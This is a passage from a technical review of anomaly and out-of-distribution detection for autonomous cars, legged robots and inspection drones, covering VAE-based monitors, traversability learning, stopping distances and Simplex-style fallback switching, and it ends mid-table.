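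In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues monitored the compressed code because they considered reconstruction error unreliable for images at the edge of the training data. They used a β-VAE, which multiplies the divergence by a factor β during training. With β above 1, training penalizes storing information in the code more heavily, so a few code numbers end up carrying most of it. The monitor uses only those numbers. If β is too high, the code loses all its information, as happened at β = 1.9 with a code of 30 numbers.

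They also wanted to identify what had changed so that the car could respond to it. For example, if the monitor attributes the problem to rain, the car can switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar (a laser scanner) instead of the camera. In a simulator, they trained the steering network DAVE-2 on two scenes and then drove it in heavier rain. The steering became inaccurate and the car hit a side wall. In another drive, the network steered well in dim light for ten seconds and badly once the scene became brighter. Both changes affected the steering, so these examples do not show how often such a monitor would react to harmless changes.

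### Motion instead of scenery

In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) say that a monitor should not raise an alarm just because a car has driven from a town into the countryside. They therefore removed most of the scenery from the VAE's input by converting the video to optical flow. Optical flow estimates how far each part of the picture has moved between two frames, assuming that a moving point keeps its brightness.

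Their monitor takes six flow images from seven consecutive frames. At 50 km/h and 25 frames a second, the frames cover 3.3 metres of driving. One encoder compresses the horizontal motion to 12 numbers and another does the same for the vertical motion. The score is the sum of the divergences of all 24 numbers.

Feng and colleagues compared the flow monitor with a VAE monitor that used reconstruction error, like the one from Vanderbilt, and with a β-VAE monitor like that of Ramakrishna and colleagues. They trained all three on ordinary driving in the simulated dataset Synthia. When they drew artificial rain over the test images, the flow monitor had an AUC of 0.980 and the other two were below 0.5. On nuScenes, a set of real driving videos, reconstruction error did better, with an AUC of 0.871 against the flow monitor's 0.834. The researchers suspected that white rain stood out more against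 the darker nuScenes images.

Dangerous motion was harder to detect. This group included cars and pedestrians suddenly appearing in the lane, a crash ahead and emergency braking. It also included turns at junctions, because the training videos showed only straight driving, so an alarm at a junction counted as correct even if a controller could have made the turn. With the threshold set to catch 95% of dangerous motion, only 48% of the flow monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 41% for the β-VAE and 40% for reconstruction error.

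The researchers raised the share of correct alarms to 83% by changing the bell curve with which they compared the codes. Most flow values in ordinary driving are close to zero, so they replaced the standard bell curve with a much narrower one fitted to the training data. The KL divergence makes training unstable with such a narrow curve, so they used the squared Wasserstein distance:

W² = (μ_q − μ_p)² + (σ_q − σ_p)²

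Here μ_q and σ_q describe the distribution for one code number, and μ_p and σ_p describe the fitted curve.

They then tested each monitor on the dataset it had not trained on. This is close to a test of harmless changes, because ordinary driving in the new dataset still counted as familiar even though the scenery differed. The flow monitor's AUC fell by at most 0.026 when it moved from nuScenes to Synthia, and by 0.053 to 0.064 in the other direction. In six of the eight tests of the other two monitors, the AUC was around or below 0.5.

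But these AUCs compare ordinary and unusual driving within the new dataset. If the new scenery raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but a threshold set in the old city would fire all the time. Feng and colleagues did not test a threshold from one dataset on the other. Their experiment also had no controller, so they could not check whether an alarm came before a driving error.

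Removing the scenery also makes some anomalies harder to detect. Artificial fog hardly changed the flow in the paper's examples. The paper presents this as an advantage because the monitor could still detect motion in fog, but it also means the monitor would give little warning of the fog itself. A car ahead travelling at the same speed would produce almost no flow either, however strange it looked.

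Feng and colleagues proposed a second monitor based on reconstruction error for poor visibility. Plain images tend to have low errors, so this monitor raises the score when an image has less entropy (a measure of its visual complexity) than the average training image. With the threshold again set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 54% to 71% for darkness in Synthia and from 63% to 79% for fog in nuScenes. The share did not improve for fog in Synthia.

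The table gives run times per decision in milliseconds. The Raspberry Pi is a small, cheap computer common in model robots, and the Edge TPU is a plug-in chip that runs neural networks with 8-bit whole numbers.

| Monitor | Workstation | Raspberry Pi | Raspberry Pi with Edge TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 12.7 | 346.5 | 492.0 |
| β-VAE code | 7.2 | 230.5 | 20.6 |
| Flow code, seven frames | 7.6 | about 500 | – |
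| Flow code, two frames | – | 149.4 | 58.3 |

Skipping the decoder saved the most time on the smallest hardware. The chip could not run most of the decoder, so the reconstruction monitor had to send its intermediate results back to the Pi over a slow cable. Part of the time difference arose because the software required Feng and colleagues to use a larger version of that network on the Pi.

To run on the Pi, the flow monitor had to use two frames instead of seven. For dangerous motion in the unfamiliar dataset, this lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 79% to 37%. The two-frame version therefore raised more than six times as many false alarms per correct alarm as the seven-frame version. These figures predate the conversion to 8-bit numbers, which reduced performance a little further.

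### Naming the factor that changed

If each number in the compressed code represented one property of the scene, a monitor could report that the rain was unfamiliar but the road was not. An engineer could then let the robot ignore new scenery and slow down for rain. This depends on identifying the right numbers, which can change with the training data. When Feng and colleagues trained the same β-VAE on another dataset, a number that had been among the most informative no longer was.

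Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, trained a 30-number code so that one number represents rain and another represents the background. They needed only groups of images that shared the same level of rain, not the exact amount in each image. A program clusters the familiar values of each number, and a new image's rain counts as unfamiliar if its rain number is unlikely to belong to any of the rain clusters.

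The 2025 work is mainly about making this encoder small enough for a robot. The researchers removed part of each layer and trained the smaller encoder to return the same codes as the original. Training it only to copy the codes might mix the properties together again, so they added two constraints. When only the rain differs between two images, the smaller encoder's rain number has to reflect the change, and its other numbers should stay the same.

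They tested the encoder in the CARLA simulator after training it on images from two cities in light and moderate rain. The original encoder had an AUC of 0.97 for unfamiliar rain and 0.88 for an unfamiliar background. Removing half of its neurons lowered these to about 0.86 and 0.80. For rain, the smaller encoder misranks about one in seven pairs of images, compared with one in 33 for the original. On the processor of a Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots, the average run time fell from 131.83 to 54.33 milliseconds and memory use fell from 12.4 to 4.37 megabytes.

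The background test also tested whether background was measured separately from rain. Images of the familiar cities counted as familiar in background even when the rain was heavier than in training or absent, so a background number that changed with the rain would have lost accuracy. The rain test is harder to interpret. Rahiminasab and colleagues used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, which fits their sample sizes only if images with familiar rain from a new city count as unfamiliar. In that case, a rain number that also changed with the city would have scored better.

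Neither test distinguished harmless changes from dangerous ones. The training images all showed rain, so dry weather counted as unfamiliar, and an alarm on a dry road counted as a correct detection. A third city counted as unfamiliar whether or not a car could have driven there, and the experiment did not include a controller. The researchers mention brightness as another property that a code could represent, but they did not test it. The monitor could not identify an unfamiliar property that had no code number of its own, such as a cracked lens, and might flag it as rain or miss it.

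The guarantees in the title limit how much worse the smaller encoder can be at copying the original on new images than on the training images, provided the new images come from the same source. They don't limit missed hazards or false alarms.

### Checking the code and the picture together

*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) accepts an image as familiar only if its code lies in the region of the training codes and its reconstruction is accurate. It uses both tests because either one alone can miss an unfamiliar image.

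Their VAE is also the classifier. Each class has a prototype, a point in the space of codes, and the network assigns an image to the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's code. If training pulled all the codes of a class onto its prototype, every image of a train would get the same code and the decoder could draw only one train. The researchers avoided this by making the penalty for distance very small near the prototype. They used a penalty of (d/2)², which is 0.01 at a distance d of 0.2 and 4 at a distance of 4. The codes stay in a compact region but can still differ within it.

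They also replaced the squared error with LPIPS, which compares two images using features extracted by a network trained on photographs. A VAE trained with squared error produced blurred reconstructions of familiar and unfamiliar images alike. To combine the two checks, the program puts both scores on the same scale and uses the larger one, so a high enough score on either check triggers the alarm.

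The railway data came from a camera on a commuter train. A program had marked possible people and trains in the video, and human checkers found 5,001 cases in which it had marked something else. Orglmeister and colleagues used these as the unfamiliar images. They trained the VAE on part of a set of 8,351 pictures of people and 8,340 of trains. It separated the rest of that set from the unfamiliar images with an AUC of 0.888, and it classified 99.5% of the familiar pictures correctly.

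The choice of unfamiliar images makes this test more relevant to failure than most. A classifier that can answer only "person" or "train" is wrong about every picture of anything else, so each alarm on those pictures was justified. Most tests with unfamiliar data, including the city test of Rahiminasab and colleagues, cannot establish that each alarm was justified.

On more varied photographs, the method did worse than several others. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and similar photographs as the unfamiliar one, its AUC was 0.653, compared with 0.827 for an ensemble of classifiers. On ImageNet, performance depended heavily on the size of the code. With one code number for every 24 pixel values, the code-based score alone had an AUC of 0.673 for similar images and 0.786 for very different ones. With one for every 96, both AUCs fell to 0.501, no better than guessing. Longer codes were not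 always better, however. Orglmeister and colleagues explain that too many numbers make it hard to assign images clearly to a prototype.

They give no run times, but the monitor is slower than scoring the code alone because it runs both the decoder and the additional LPIPS network on every image. They attribute the good railway result partly to the similarity of the pictures, which all had the same viewpoint and varied little in weather and light. The test therefore contained few harmless changes, and snow or darkness might make many ordinary trains look unfamiliar.

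## Legged and inspection robots that treat unfamiliar as unsafe

A single score for a whole image can make a robot slow down or stop, but it doesn't indicate a safer direction. A robot that scores each patch of ground separately can treat unfamiliar patches as obstacles and walk round them. A false alarm then causes only a detour, unless the ground is unfamiliar on every side.

### Learning from footholds

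*Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter, 2020) describes an anomaly detector for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Outdoors, the shape of the ground can mislead a robot, because deep mud is dangerous even though it is flat, and tall grass looks like an obstacle even when the robot can push through it. An ordinary classifier would need examples of dangerous ground, and collecting them would mean letting the robot fall. The researchers therefore trained the detector only on ground that the robot had walked on safely.

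A person steered the robot through a park, a forest and farmland for about two and a half hours. A program located each foothold in the recorded camera images and cut out a 32-by-32-pixel patch around it. This produced 10,000 training patches without manual labelling. For testing, the researchers recorded new walks at a training site for rescue workers, in sun, rain and twilight, on wet ground, and near a controlled fire. Each walk supplied about 500 walkable patches from footholds and 500 untraversable ones that the researchers marked by hand.

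They compared reconstruction error with deep SVDD, the method from the Vanderbilt experiments, and with a normalizing flow. A flow is a reversible network g that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple one, such as a bell curve, so that a program can calculate exact probabilities:

−log p(y) = −log p_Z(g(y)) − log |det ∂g/∂y|

Here y is the encoder's code for a patch and p_Z is the simple distribution. The last term corrects for stretching by g. For example, if y is a single number and g doubles distances around it, this term doubles the density there. In the best version, the researchers first trained the flow's encoder as part of an autoencoder and then left it unchanged.

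The table gives the AUC for telling untraversable patches from walkable ones in sunshine. "Surface direction" is the direction each bit of surface faces, calculated from the depth image. For deep SVDD, the table shows the best of four versions for each input.

| Input | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | Flow, fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.390 | 0.706 | 0.643 |
| Depth | 0.761 | 0.800 | 0.814 |
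| Colour and depth | 0.639 | 0.718 | 0.846 |
| Depth and surface direction | 0.928 | 0.893 | 0.901 |
| Colour, depth and surface direction | 0.942 | 0.543 | 0.950 |
| The same, with depth aligned to gravity | 0.945 | 0.623 | 0.951 |

With colour alone, the autoencoder scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Wellhausen and colleagues point out that concrete walls and asphalt streets have almost the same texture, so a colour image cannot separate them. The score probably fell below 0.5 because a bare wall is easier to reconstruct than grass, which is another effect of plain images. Surface direction solves the problem, since a wall and a street face different ways.

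Adding colour to depth raised the flow's AUC but lowered the autoencoder's from 0.761 to 0.639. The autoencoder's score averages the error across all inputs, so harmless differences in colour can hide a useful error in depth. Wellhausen and colleagues likewise call comparing appearances a poor way to measure similarity.

The flow ranked first and the autoencoder second, but with the best input they differed by only 0.006, less than the flow's standard deviation of 0.015 over ten training runs. The autoencoder was also faster, taking 9.4 milliseconds per image on a small robot computer compared with 42.9 for the flow. This comparison gives little reason to abandon reconstruction error, provided that the robot measures the shape of the ground as well as its colour.

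A detector with a high AUC can still reject most of the ground a robot could walk on. For safety, the researchers wanted a threshold that would accept no more than 5% of untraversable patches. At that threshold, the detector trained on the full training set accepted only 43% of the walkable patches in sunshine. Adding patches from the test site helped considerably. In sunshine, a training set of at most 2,000 patches, including some from the site, gave better results than 10,000 patches from elsewhere. But the robot had followed the same general path on each walk, so the added patches probably showed much of the same ground as the test patches.

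Wellhausen and colleagues explain how to project the scores onto a map for a path planner, but a person steered the robot in all the recordings. The study therefore did not measure how often the robot would have avoided a fall or refused a good path if it had chosen its own way.

### Reconstruction error as a map of where to drive

Schmid, Atha and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Traversability Prediction by Learning to Reconstruct Safe Terrain*, applied the idea to a fast off-road vehicle. They projected the wheel tracks of the next four seconds, about 35 metres of driving, back into each camera image and removed the parts hidden behind bushes or rocks. A VAE received the whole image, but training counted its error only inside the tracks:

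L = (1/wh) Σ m · (x̂ − x)²

The mask m is 1 on the tracks and 0 elsewhere, and w and h are the image's width and height. The network learns to reconstruct only what the vehicle has driven over, so a large error marks a region as high-risk.

The researchers collected 2,000 images in the Arroyo Seco, a dry riverbed in California, and 2,000 in the Mojave Desert. They tested the networks on other images in which people had marked ground and vegetation. The best network, trained on the Mojave images, rated 85.1% of the ground in the Arroyo as low-risk and 81.1% of the vegetation there as high-risk. In the Mojave, where it had trained, it rated only 67.1% of the ground as low-risk. Networks trained in the Arroyo did little better than chance in the Mojave, with AUCs between 0.541 and 0.596.

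Shadows caused many of the errors. The networks rated about 60% of shadowed ground as high-risk, although shadows are clearly harmless. The vegetation labels are less clear-cut, because the vehicle could drive over some of the small bushes. Schmid and colleagues accept the labels as an approximation, since a bush can hide hazards or puncture a tyre.

Later systems relied less on pixels. Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Visual Navigation*, used a network already trained on large collections of images to turn each part of a picture into a list of up to 384 numbers, or features. A small network then learns during the walk how easy each part is to cross, by comparing the robot's actual speed with the speed it was commanded to reach. Ground the robot has not walked on has no such measurement, so the program labels it as untraversable, but with a weight that depends on the reconstruction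 error r of its features:

weight = 1 − c, where c = exp(−(r − μ)² / (2(kσ)²))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors on walked ground, k sets the tolerance, and c is 1 whenever r is below μ. Suppose μ is 0.02, σ is 0.01 and k is 2. A patch with an error of 0.04 gets a weight of 0.39, so the label "untraversable" has limited influence. At an error of 0.08, the weight is 0.99. If the robot later walks on such a patch, the measured value replaces the label.

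After a person had steered ANYmal through a wood for two minutes, this system drove it to all eight goals, some deliberately placed behind trees. In other tests, the system rated high grass as walkable, while two methods based on shape did not. On a footpath in a park, the researchers made one run less cautious by raising k from 2 to 3 and allowing more false positives. The robot then strayed onto patches of mud that looked like the path, and a person had to correct it.

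*Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision* (2024) similarly reconstructs features to hide regions such as sky and trees, where a legged robot's predictions about the ground would be meaningless. It sets a new threshold for each image by fitting two bell curves to the image's reconstruction errors. *I Move Therefore I Learn* (2025) compares a VAE's codes for each part of a map with the codes of ground the robot has already crossed, instead of using reconstruction error.

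### Mist, cables and screws

In *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (2022, first released in 2021), Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues tested autoencoders for indoor inspection robots on three datasets totaling 207,717 frames. One dataset came from simulated drone flights through water tunnels, another from a real drone in a factory, and the third from a wheeled robot in the corridors beneath a university building. They trained the autoencoders only on normal frames.

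Each autoencoder took a 64 by 64 pixel input, but the camera frames were 512 by 512, so the researchers could either shrink the frame eightfold and score it whole, or cut small patches from a larger version and average their scores. The table shows the AUC for most of the anomalies they tested.

| Anomaly | Whole frame, shrunk eightfold | Patches, shrunk fourfold | Patches, full resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
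| Mist in the factory | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Tape stretched between walls | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Wet tunnel ceiling | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Roots hanging in a tunnel | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Dust in a tunnel | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Dirty or tilted camera | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar floor mat | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Person in a corridor | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Puddle | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
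| Hanging cable | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Screws on the floor | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

An autoencoder that saw only small patches gave mist a lower error than normal factory frames in nine comparisons out of ten, because each patch of mist is pale and smooth and therefore easy to reconstruct. The whole-frame autoencoder gave mist a high error because it could not reproduce the mist's large shape. No single scale worked for everything. A screw ten pixels wide shrinks to about one pixel in the whole-frame version, but the full-resolution version barely detected screws either.

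The whole-frame version had an average AUC of 0.82 across the three datasets, but its results were near random for tape, hanging cables and dust, all of which can bring down or disorient a drone. In a third of comparisons, it scored a corridor with a person in it as more familiar than an empty one.

The researchers also ran the whole-frame version on board a flying quadcopter. In a recording from the factory, it raised an alarm in mist and again as the drone passed under the tape. Detecting the tape once is weak evidence against the AUC of 0.48 for tape, though the tape may have been easier to detect at close range.

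*Novelty Detection for Multispectral Images with Application to Planetary Exploration* (Kerner, Wellington and colleagues, 2019) reports the same difficulty with Mars rover images. A single error number separated typical from novel images with at most 78.0% accuracy, while calling every test image typical would have achieved 75.8%.

### Training with a few known anomalies

Engineers usually know some of the hazards in advance. In a follow-up, Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, recorded 132,838 corridor frames, including 27,716 that showed one of 16 types of anomaly. They compressed each frame with an autoencoder and trained a normalizing flow on the codes. For pairs of one normal and one anomalous frame, they added the loss

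max(0, 100 + s_normal − s_anomaly)

where s is the negative log-likelihood. If the normal frame scores 50 and the anomaly 120, the loss is 30, and it disappears once the anomaly scores at least 100 more than the normal frame.

Reconstruction error had an AUC of 0.67, and the flow trained without anomalies had an AUC of 0.73. Adding the known anomalies to the flow's training data raised its AUC to 0.80. An ordinary classifier trained on the same normal and anomalous codes reached only 0.73. With 64 anomalous frames, the flow's AUC was 0.75, and it hardly improved beyond about 1,000 frames. Most of the gain was on the types of anomaly included in training. Detection of other types improved only slightly, and only when training included more than six types.

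These scores also count unnecessary alarms as correct detections. The researchers write that some anomalies, such as puddles, endanger the robot, while others, such as hanging cellophane, are harmless. Training treated both kinds alike, so the flow learned to raise its anomaly score for cellophane too. An engineer could instead include harmless oddities among the normal training images and use only hazards as examples of anomalies, but the researchers did not test this.

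### The objection that new ground may be walkable

In *Do You Know the Way?*, Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell (2025) argue that detectors like those of Wellhausen, Schmid and Mattamala can be overly conservative. These detectors link familiarity with walkability, so they may reject new ground that the robot could cross. Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell propose having the robot ask a person.

Their robot compares each camera image with the images that a person has already labelled, using a list of 384 numbers that a large pretrained network produces for the whole image. If the distance d to the nearest labelled image satisfies

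d ≥ μ + ασ

the robot stops and requests help. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between each labelled image and its nearest neighbour, and a lower α means more requests. The person sees two marked pixels and chooses which is easier to cross, or that they are equal. Each answer takes about 1.5 seconds, and the robot then retrains its traversability network in about a tenth of a second.

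Reconstruction error has a smaller role in this design, where it selects one of the pixels a person judges. The person compares the pixel in the new image whose features the network reconstructs worst with a well-reconstructed pixel from an earlier image. An unfamiliar patch therefore prompts a question instead of being rejected. In tests with ten runs per setting, 80% of runs succeeded in one environment and 90% in another, compared with 70% in each when the program picked pixels at random. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

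The researchers compared their robot with *Wild Visual Navigation* on five simulated tasks in a forest, a warehouse and a car park, with ten runs of each task.

| Method | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| *Wild Visual Navigation*, learning only during the run | 11 |
| The same, after five minutes of steering by a person | 45 |
| Asking a person, α = 1 | 47 |
| Asking a person, α = 2 | 40 |
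| Network trained beforehand on 4,858 labelled images | 50 |

The researchers did not count how much good ground each method rejected, so these results don't measure the fault the objection describes. A run could fail because the robot refused walkable ground or because it hit something. The comparison does show that a robot in a new place needs information from a person, through either steering or answers. The difference between 47 and 45 successes is too small to matter. Asking took less of the person's time, about one minute per successful run at α = 1 instead of five, but the person had to be available throughout. The network that did not need to ask did best, because its training images covered all the test environments.

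The earlier studies' own results support the objection more strongly. Their detectors rejected walkable patches and shadowed ground, for example, and Wellhausen and colleagues' detector also flagged tall vegetation because its training set contained only short grass. The best answer to the objection comes from Mattamala and colleagues, whose robot accepted high grass after a few minutes of walking through it. Their system still has trouble with unfamiliar ground that nobody has demonstrated, because it initially labels such ground "untraversable".

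The assumption that unfamiliar ground is unsafe is still in use. *STONE Dataset* (2026), a collection of off-road recordings, fits a bell curve to the shape of the ground along the robot's path and labels other ground non-traversable if it falls outside the central 95%. If the curve fits, about 5% of ground just like the driven path would get that label.

### When a detour is cheaper than a fall

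Mantegazza and colleagues defend the cautious rule by analogy with neophobia, the tendency of animals to avoid things just because they are new. Their example is a drone inspecting several kilometres of water tunnel without a radio link. If it crashes, the operators lose both the drone and the recording that would have explained the crash. But when the drone turns back at something odd, they can look at the images, mark a harmless object as safe and send the drone out again.

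Suppose a detour takes 20 seconds and recovering the robot from a fall takes two hours. Walking round a patch then saves time on average if the chance of falling on it exceeds 20/7,200, or about 0.3%. Detours could therefore be worthwhile even if most of the patches the detector flags are safe. But reconstruction error is not a probability of falling, so engineers would have to estimate that probability from other data. And if the only way forward crosses unfamiliar ground, a robot that refuses to cross it can't complete its mission.

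Field trials with other kinds of planner show both sides of this trade-off. In one trial in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), a learned planner treated a log as crossable, while a planner based on shape rejected the surrounding grass and bushes and found no path. *TravSUITE* (2026) describes a 1.4-kilometre course where a vehicle had to avoid unfamiliar obstacles but drive through tall vegetation. Making its planner less tolerant of risk slowed the vehicle, but a person had to intervene fewer times.

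### Leg sensors instead of cameras

A monitor that reconstructs signals from the robot's own body might avoid many of the false alarms described above, because shadows and new floor mats do not affect a motor. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni, 2026) uses reconstruction error to detect whether a four-legged robot has lost a leg, so that it can later switch to a three-legged gait.

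For each leg, the autoencoder receives the leg's position, its velocity and the currents in two hip motors 60 times a second. It compresses these four numbers to two, then reconstructs the original four. The data came from 170 trials of pronking, a gait in which the robot hops with its legs together. The robot was intact in 70 trials and had one damaged leg in the other 100. The autoencoder trained only on data from the intact robot, and the error threshold was the mean training error plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

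The monitor flagged 99.89% of samples when the left front leg was missing and 96.86% when the right front leg was missing. It also flagged 15.61% and 17.52% of the samples from the intact robot, which is about ten false flags a second. The researchers accepted this because they considered a missed fault worse than a false alarm. They did not test a rule that waits until most samples in a second are flagged. Such a rule might remove nearly all the false alarms, unless they cluster in one part of the hop.

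The detection rates probably overstate what the monitor would achieve when a leg fails. Stewart-Height and colleagues tuned the multiple in the threshold on both intact and damaged data. The damaged robot also appears to have been hopping with the three-legged gait already, so the gait as well as the damage may have changed the readings. A robot that has just lost a leg would still be trying to use all four. A missing leg is a large fault, and a worn motor would probably change the readings much less.

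Body sensor readings also vary for harmless reasons. *Variational Inference for On-line Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Time Series* (2016) points out that a joint torque can be normal in one arm position and abnormal in another. *Effect of Gait Design on Proprioceptive Sensing of Terrain Properties* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that uses its legs to measure the ground at every step, on sand and on an artificial crust. Stepping onto sand must therefore change the leg's signals, and a fault detector trained on a hard floor might mistake that change for damage. A heavier load or a steeper slope could cause the same mistake.

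In the 2026 study, the robot hopped at different speeds and under two rules for placing its feet. These harmless variations appeared in both the training and the test data, and the researchers report no tests on new ground or with a new load. Four leg signals plausibly vary in fewer irrelevant ways than thousands of pixels, but this experiment does not show that they do. A direct test would keep the threshold fixed, send an intact robot across sand with a heavy pack, and count the false alarms. Even a perfect leg monitor could not replace the camera, because it detects soft ground only after a foot has landed on it.

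## What the robot does after an alarm

A camera can give an earlier warning than a leg sensor, but a moving robot needs distance to stop and covers some of it before the alarm fires. The alarm helps only if a safer action is still available.

### Stopping distance and detection delay

A car travelling at speed v with a braking deceleration of a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 4 m/s, with braking at 4 m/s², this is 2 m. If the alarm fires τ seconds after a hazard comes into view, the car first covers vτ at full speed, so it needs

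d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 4 m/s, each 0.1 seconds of delay adds 0.4 m to the stopping distance. Rules that suppress false alarms make the delay longer. A trigger that waits for ten high scores in a row at 20 frames a second takes about half a second, which roughly doubles the stopping distance to 4 m. The Vanderbilt monitor's average delay of 0.93 seconds in simulated rain would add 3.7 m at the same speed.

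If engineers cannot shorten the delay, the robot has to drive more slowly. When a hazard first becomes visible 4 m ahead, this car can stop in time from 5.7 m/s with no delay, from 4 m/s with a delay of half a second, and from only 1.3 m/s with a delay of three seconds.

*Perception Simplex* (2022) applies the same braking formula to a simulated car that brakes at 7.5 m/s². With no delay, the car needs 20.9 m to stop from the design's speed limit of 17.71 m/s. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adds that the stopping distance plus the distance traveled during computation must be shorter than the distance at which the system is certain to detect an obstacle. Reconstruction error has no guaranteed detection distance. A traffic cone might push the error over the threshold at 5 m on a patterned floor, which already raises the error, but only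 at 2 m on a plain floor. Engineers would have to measure the detection distance for each kind of hazard and background.

The car may also be speeding up when the hazard appears. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) therefore bases the safe distance on the robot's maximum acceleration as well as its speed, its braking force and the time between controller decisions. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a delay of 0.1 seconds, it covers 0.41 m, reaches 4.2 m/s and needs another 2.21 m to stop, for a total of 2.62 m instead of 2.4 m.

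### Switching in time

Control engineers call a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains the role of recoverable states in Simplex, a standard design that pairs a high-performance controller nobody can verify with a simpler one that engineers have proved safe. Simplex must switch to the simpler controller before the system leaves the recoverable states. A common rule is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system could move in one time step, and switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. For the car at constant speed, with a time step of 0.1 seconds, this means braking when the free space ahead falls below 2.4 m.

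This rule uses the robot's position and speed, while a novelty trigger uses the image. Reconstruction error can be low when the car is 2 m from a familiar wall, and it can rise after the car has passed the last point where it could have stopped. The MIT planner of 2015 had this weakness. Its prior was an emergency-stop rule, but in familiar corridors the car broke that rule by several metres. If the scene became unfamiliar halfway round a corner, the car might have been going too fast to follow the rule.

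### Switching back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. They added a way to return control. A navigating robot needs this too, because otherwise a single unfamiliar poster could keep it moving slowly long after it has passed the poster.

A robot that leaves the fallback as soon as the error falls below the alarm threshold can switch back and forth. Suppose the threshold is 0.050 and the errors on six successive frames are 0.048, 0.051, 0.049, 0.052, 0.047 and 0.039. With one threshold, the robot enters the fallback on the second frame, leaves on the third, enters again on the fourth and leaves on the fifth. At 20 frames a second, it would brake and accelerate twice in a fraction of a second. With a separate threshold of 0.040 for returning control,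 it enters the fallback on the second frame and stays there until the sixth. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses hysteresis in a Simplex controller. It measures how far the system is from its resting point by V(x) = xᵀPx, where x is the system's state and P is a fixed matrix. The safe controller can bring the system back to rest from anywhere with V(x) ≤ c, but it hands over control only when V(x) ≤ αc, with α between 0 and 1. V grows with the square of the distance, so if α is 0.25, the system must be within half the outer limit's distance from rest in any given direction.

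Another remedy is to keep the robot in the fallback for a minimum time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that rapid switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. The safe controller therefore keeps control for a set dwell time.

Hysteresis can keep the robot slow unnecessarily in familiar places that are hard to reconstruct. A corridor with a normal error of 0.045 never triggers an alarm, but a robot that enters it in the fallback will drive slowly all the way to the end. Hysteresis also doesn't prevent a slower cycle. A robot may back away from a strange object until the object is out of view and the error has dropped well below 0.040, then resume its route and meet the same object again.

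### Turning away from the unfamiliar part of the image

A robot that stops in front of a strange object keeps receiving the same image, so its alarm may never clear. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) gives a robot four responses: backtrack, turn left, turn right, or ask a person for help. The choice depends on which part of the image caused the alarm.

InFeR does not use reconstruction error. The researchers retrain the controller so that its encoder returns a probability distribution over codes, as in a VAE, but the decoder outputs a driving command instead of an image. Training maximises

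E[log p(a|z)] − β · KL(q(z|o) ‖ p(z))

where o is the camera input, z the code, a the command a human driver gave, and β the weight on the divergence. The novelty score is the KL divergence of the code from a standard bell curve. The code only has to support driving, so it should leave out details that don't affect the command.

To set the alarm threshold, the researchers cut held-out drives into segments of equal length, average the scores at each time step, and add a margin large enough to cover a chosen share of the segments. They say the segments are exchangeable because they do not overlap, but two segments from the same drive can still show the same corridor.

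After an alarm, a method called Grad-CAM calculates how much each region of the encoder's last layer of image features contributed to the divergence. The resulting heat map has three vertical strips. If the left or right strip is bright, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise it backtracks by replaying its recent commands in reverse. If the alarm persists after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and asks for help. Backtracking assumes that the path behind is still clear, but a person may have stepped into it.

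Wang and colleagues first tested detection on 180 ten-second recordings. Half contained a failure near the end: a blacked-out camera, a blocked path, or a person or object suddenly close by. All the recordings came from new places, and half of those places did not resemble the training data. A detector that reacted to any new office would therefore have raised false alarms on the normal recordings. InFeR did best when it used a controller with a memory of earlier frames.

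The same test included a VAE scored by both its reconstruction error and the KL divergence of its code. With the same weights, KL divergence detected failures better. Reconstruction error missed some blocked paths with few visual features, another case of plain images being easy to reconstruct, and it raised false alarms on fine texture. InFeR also made mistakes, such as reacting too early to chairs and tables.

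The researchers then ran InFeR on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, with 20 trials of each failure. They used two controllers: DECISION, which follows paths, and GNM, which heads for a place shown in a photograph. The table gives the number of trials in which the robot recovered, or correctly asked for help when it could not recover. In the "random" column, the robot ignored the heat map and chose its responses at random.

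| Failure | DECISION | DECISION, random | GNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out camera | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | 19 | 15 | – |
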